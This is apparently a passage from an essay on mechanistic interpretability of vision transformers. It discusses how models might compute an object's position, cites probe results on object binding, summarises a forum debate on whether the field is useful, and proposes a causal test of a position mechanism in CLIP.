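The position mechanism could plausibly recur in the perceptual stage. If an object's patches attend evenly to one another and their values contain coordinates, each patch receives the centre of its own object. The hand-built model does the same calculation but has a worse way of selecting patches. This calculation wouldn't give the object's size unless some attention also went to a token outside the object, as in the letter-counting models.

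Large models seem to contain the information needed for this selection. Li, Salehi and colleagues (2025), in *Does Object Binding Naturally Emerge in Large Pretrained Vision Transformers?*, tested whether a small classifier, called a probe, could predict from two patches' vectors whether the patches belonged to the same object. They used photographs of everyday scenes with labelled objects. Most pairs of patches belong to different objects, so always answering "different" is right 72.6% of the time. The share of errors removed in the table is relative to that baseline.

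| Model | Best accuracy | Baseline errors removed | Depth of best layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2-Large | 90.2% | 64% | 78% |
| DINOv2-Small | 86.7% | 51% | 100% |
| ViT-L trained on labels | 84.2% | 42% | 39% |
| CLIP ViT-L | 82.9% | 38% | 65% |
| MAE ViT-L | 76.3% | 14% | 13% |

MAE learns by filling in missing patches, and its low score suggests that this ability depends on what a model is trained to do, not only on its architecture. Training a model only to report the position of a single white shape does little to develop that ability.

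The best probe multiplies two projected patch vectors, much as attention multiplies a query and a key. A probe that only adds weighted features did worse. In the one-layer position model, a patch's score depends on that patch alone. The two ways of selecting patches therefore differ, even if the averaging that follows is the same.

A successful probe shows only that information is present. Li and colleagues also removed the same-object signal from the model's activations, and performance on later tasks fell, which makes it more likely that the model uses the signal. They did not test whether the model uses it to compute a position.

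Large models can also lack seemingly basic geometric information. In *Foundations in Multimodal Mechanistic Interpretability*, Rudman describes vision-language models as "shape-blind". Their vision components place geometrically different shapes in the same region of their internal space, and the models Rudman tested almost never counted the sides of abstract shapes correctly. A researcher should therefore check that a large model can report position before looking for the circuit that does it.

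### The dispute over usefulness

The commenter on Joseph's post who objected to the word "crucial" compared her case to fusion power. Many countries will eventually need fusion plants, but that is no reason to expand construction beyond the United States while nobody has a working plant. The commenter thought the main obstacle for mechanistic interpretability was showing that it could work in even one domain. Joseph mostly agreed and said the objection might change how she presented the project.

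Someone else in the thread defended the field by pointing out that it had explained how language models learn from examples in their prompts, but others doubted that this explanation was complete. The same person said the aim was to demystify models, not to achieve tangible results. A commenter replied that the research should be judged by whether it accomplishes something specific better than existing methods, at least in a test environment, and that mechanistic interpretability basically never had.

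Another commenter gave two reasons why images might be the better place to start. The first was that capable image models are small, which narrows the gap between them and toy models. *The surprising parameter efficiency of vision models* gives 890 million parameters for the original Stable Diffusion, an image generator, and 175 billion for GPT-3, nearly 200 times as many. The second was that researchers know the exact correct output for some image models, whereas nobody knows the correct probabilities for the next word of a text. For example, an autoencoder should return the image it received, and a network that stores a 3D scene should match the output of the software that drew it.

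This argument applies well to dSprites, where a program supplies the right answer for every image. It applies less well to large classifiers, because the commenter was mainly thinking of generators and autoencoders.

The other reason was a hunch that working with language leads researchers to look only for concepts they already have names for, and that working with images might force them to deal with useful concepts nobody has named. Joseph went further in her reply, suggesting that interpreting other kinds of data could be the general case and interpreting language a special case. Size and position are poor examples for the argument about unnamed concepts, because both already had names.

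Researchers still disagree about how useful mechanistic interpretability is. *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?*, a discussion, opens with the position that current work is far from useful and fails to explain much of models' performance, though the field is new and could improve. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* is more optimistic about the goal but says that many problems must be solved before many of the benefits can follow. By July 2025, Neel Nanda, who had collaborated on Joseph's post and led Google DeepMind's interpretability team, had moved away from hoping to reverse-engineer models completely.

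Joseph has continued to argue for work beyond language. In a later post, *Bridging the VLM and mech interp communities for multimodal interpretability*, she calls herself "pretty bearish" on prioritising language models. In 2025, Joseph and colleagues blamed slow progress in vision partly on a lack of accessible tools and pretrained weights.

A practical result would answer the complaint most directly. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* reports a possible example, in which people used its circuits to find and reduce an image classifier's reliance on misleading cues. To meet the commenter's standard, this approach would have to work better than other ways of correcting the classifier. A tiny position model can't meet that standard directly, because a few lines of code can already locate a white square. Its practical value depends on whether explaining how it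 works helps with a larger model.

### A test for the position mechanism

A researcher could look for the predicted mechanism in the version of CLIP that Lepori and colleagues used, which has patches 16 pixels wide. Like the dSprites model, CLIP takes its answer from the CLS token. It also scores how well an image fits a caption, so the researcher can use captions to ask about position without training a new readout.

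The images could show a cut-out dog pasted at many horizontal positions on ordinary backgrounds. CLIP's score for "a dog on the right" minus its score for "a dog on the left" gives a left-right signal. If this signal doesn't change with the dog's position, an object detector would suit the test better than CLIP, because detectors have to output coordinates.

Using the model's own output is important because a probe could find the dog's position in heads that contribute nothing to the answer. Any head that attends to the dog is likely to pass on some trace of the position vectors there, whether or not a later layer uses it.

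The CLS token's attention in roughly the last third of the layers is the first thing to check, since Li and colleagues found the clearest same-object signal about two thirds of the way through a larger CLIP model. The first six layers are also worth checking, because an object's patches may already calculate its centre there. The researcher should look for all three parts of the mechanism in the same heads.

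| Part | Measurement | Counts as finding it | Counts against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention follows the object | Each patch's attention score and how much of the patch the dog covers | Scores rise with coverage wherever the dog is | The head attends to fixed places, or only to the dog's face |
| Values carry coordinates | The average vector at each place over thousands of photographs, multiplied by V and O | One direction changes steadily from left to right and is alike in every row | No steady change, or a different pattern in each row |
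| The answer uses the average | A change to the coordinates in the values, with everything else fixed | The left-right signal moves by about the predicted amount | It hardly moves, or moves as much with random heads |

Attention scores before the softmax are better to examine than the final weights, because a weak-attention version would leave the weights almost equal. Joseph noticed that the scores sometimes look easier to interpret in ordinary ViTs as well.

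For the third part, swapping attention weights between two images would work in the dSprites model but not here. The head would attend to background where the dog was in the other image, and the signal could change just because the dog was missing from the head's output. To avoid this, the researcher changes only the coordinates. For each patch that shows the dog, the researcher subtracts the average vector for its position and adds the average vector for the position five patches (80 pixels) to the right, but only in the input to the head's values. If those patches receive 60% of the head's attention, its average position should move by 60% of 80 pixels, or 48 pixels.

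If the chosen heads carry the whole signal, this edit should change the signal almost as much as moving the dog by 80 pixels does. It would be reasonable to require that editing the chosen heads produces at least half of that change, and that editing the same number of random heads produces at most a tenth. The researcher should publish these thresholds in advance, choose the heads using half of the cut-out objects, and test them on the rest. This version of CLIP has 144 heads, so if an irrelevant head passes the test one time in 20, about seven heads would pass by chance.

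An image with a large dog on one side and a small dog on the other would show how much of the dSprites explanation applies to a large vision model. If the head averages over everything that looks like a dog, its position estimate should lie between the two dogs, closer to the larger one. If the estimate is the centre of one dog, the network has selected an object before averaging, which the one-layer model can't do.

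Pasted objects have unnaturally sharp edges, so the heads should also pass the tests on unedited photographs for which people have labelled the objects' outlines. If attention follows the object and the value vectors encode its coordinates, but the edit doesn't change the model's answer, the researcher has found a representation of the object's position but not the mechanism that produces the answer.
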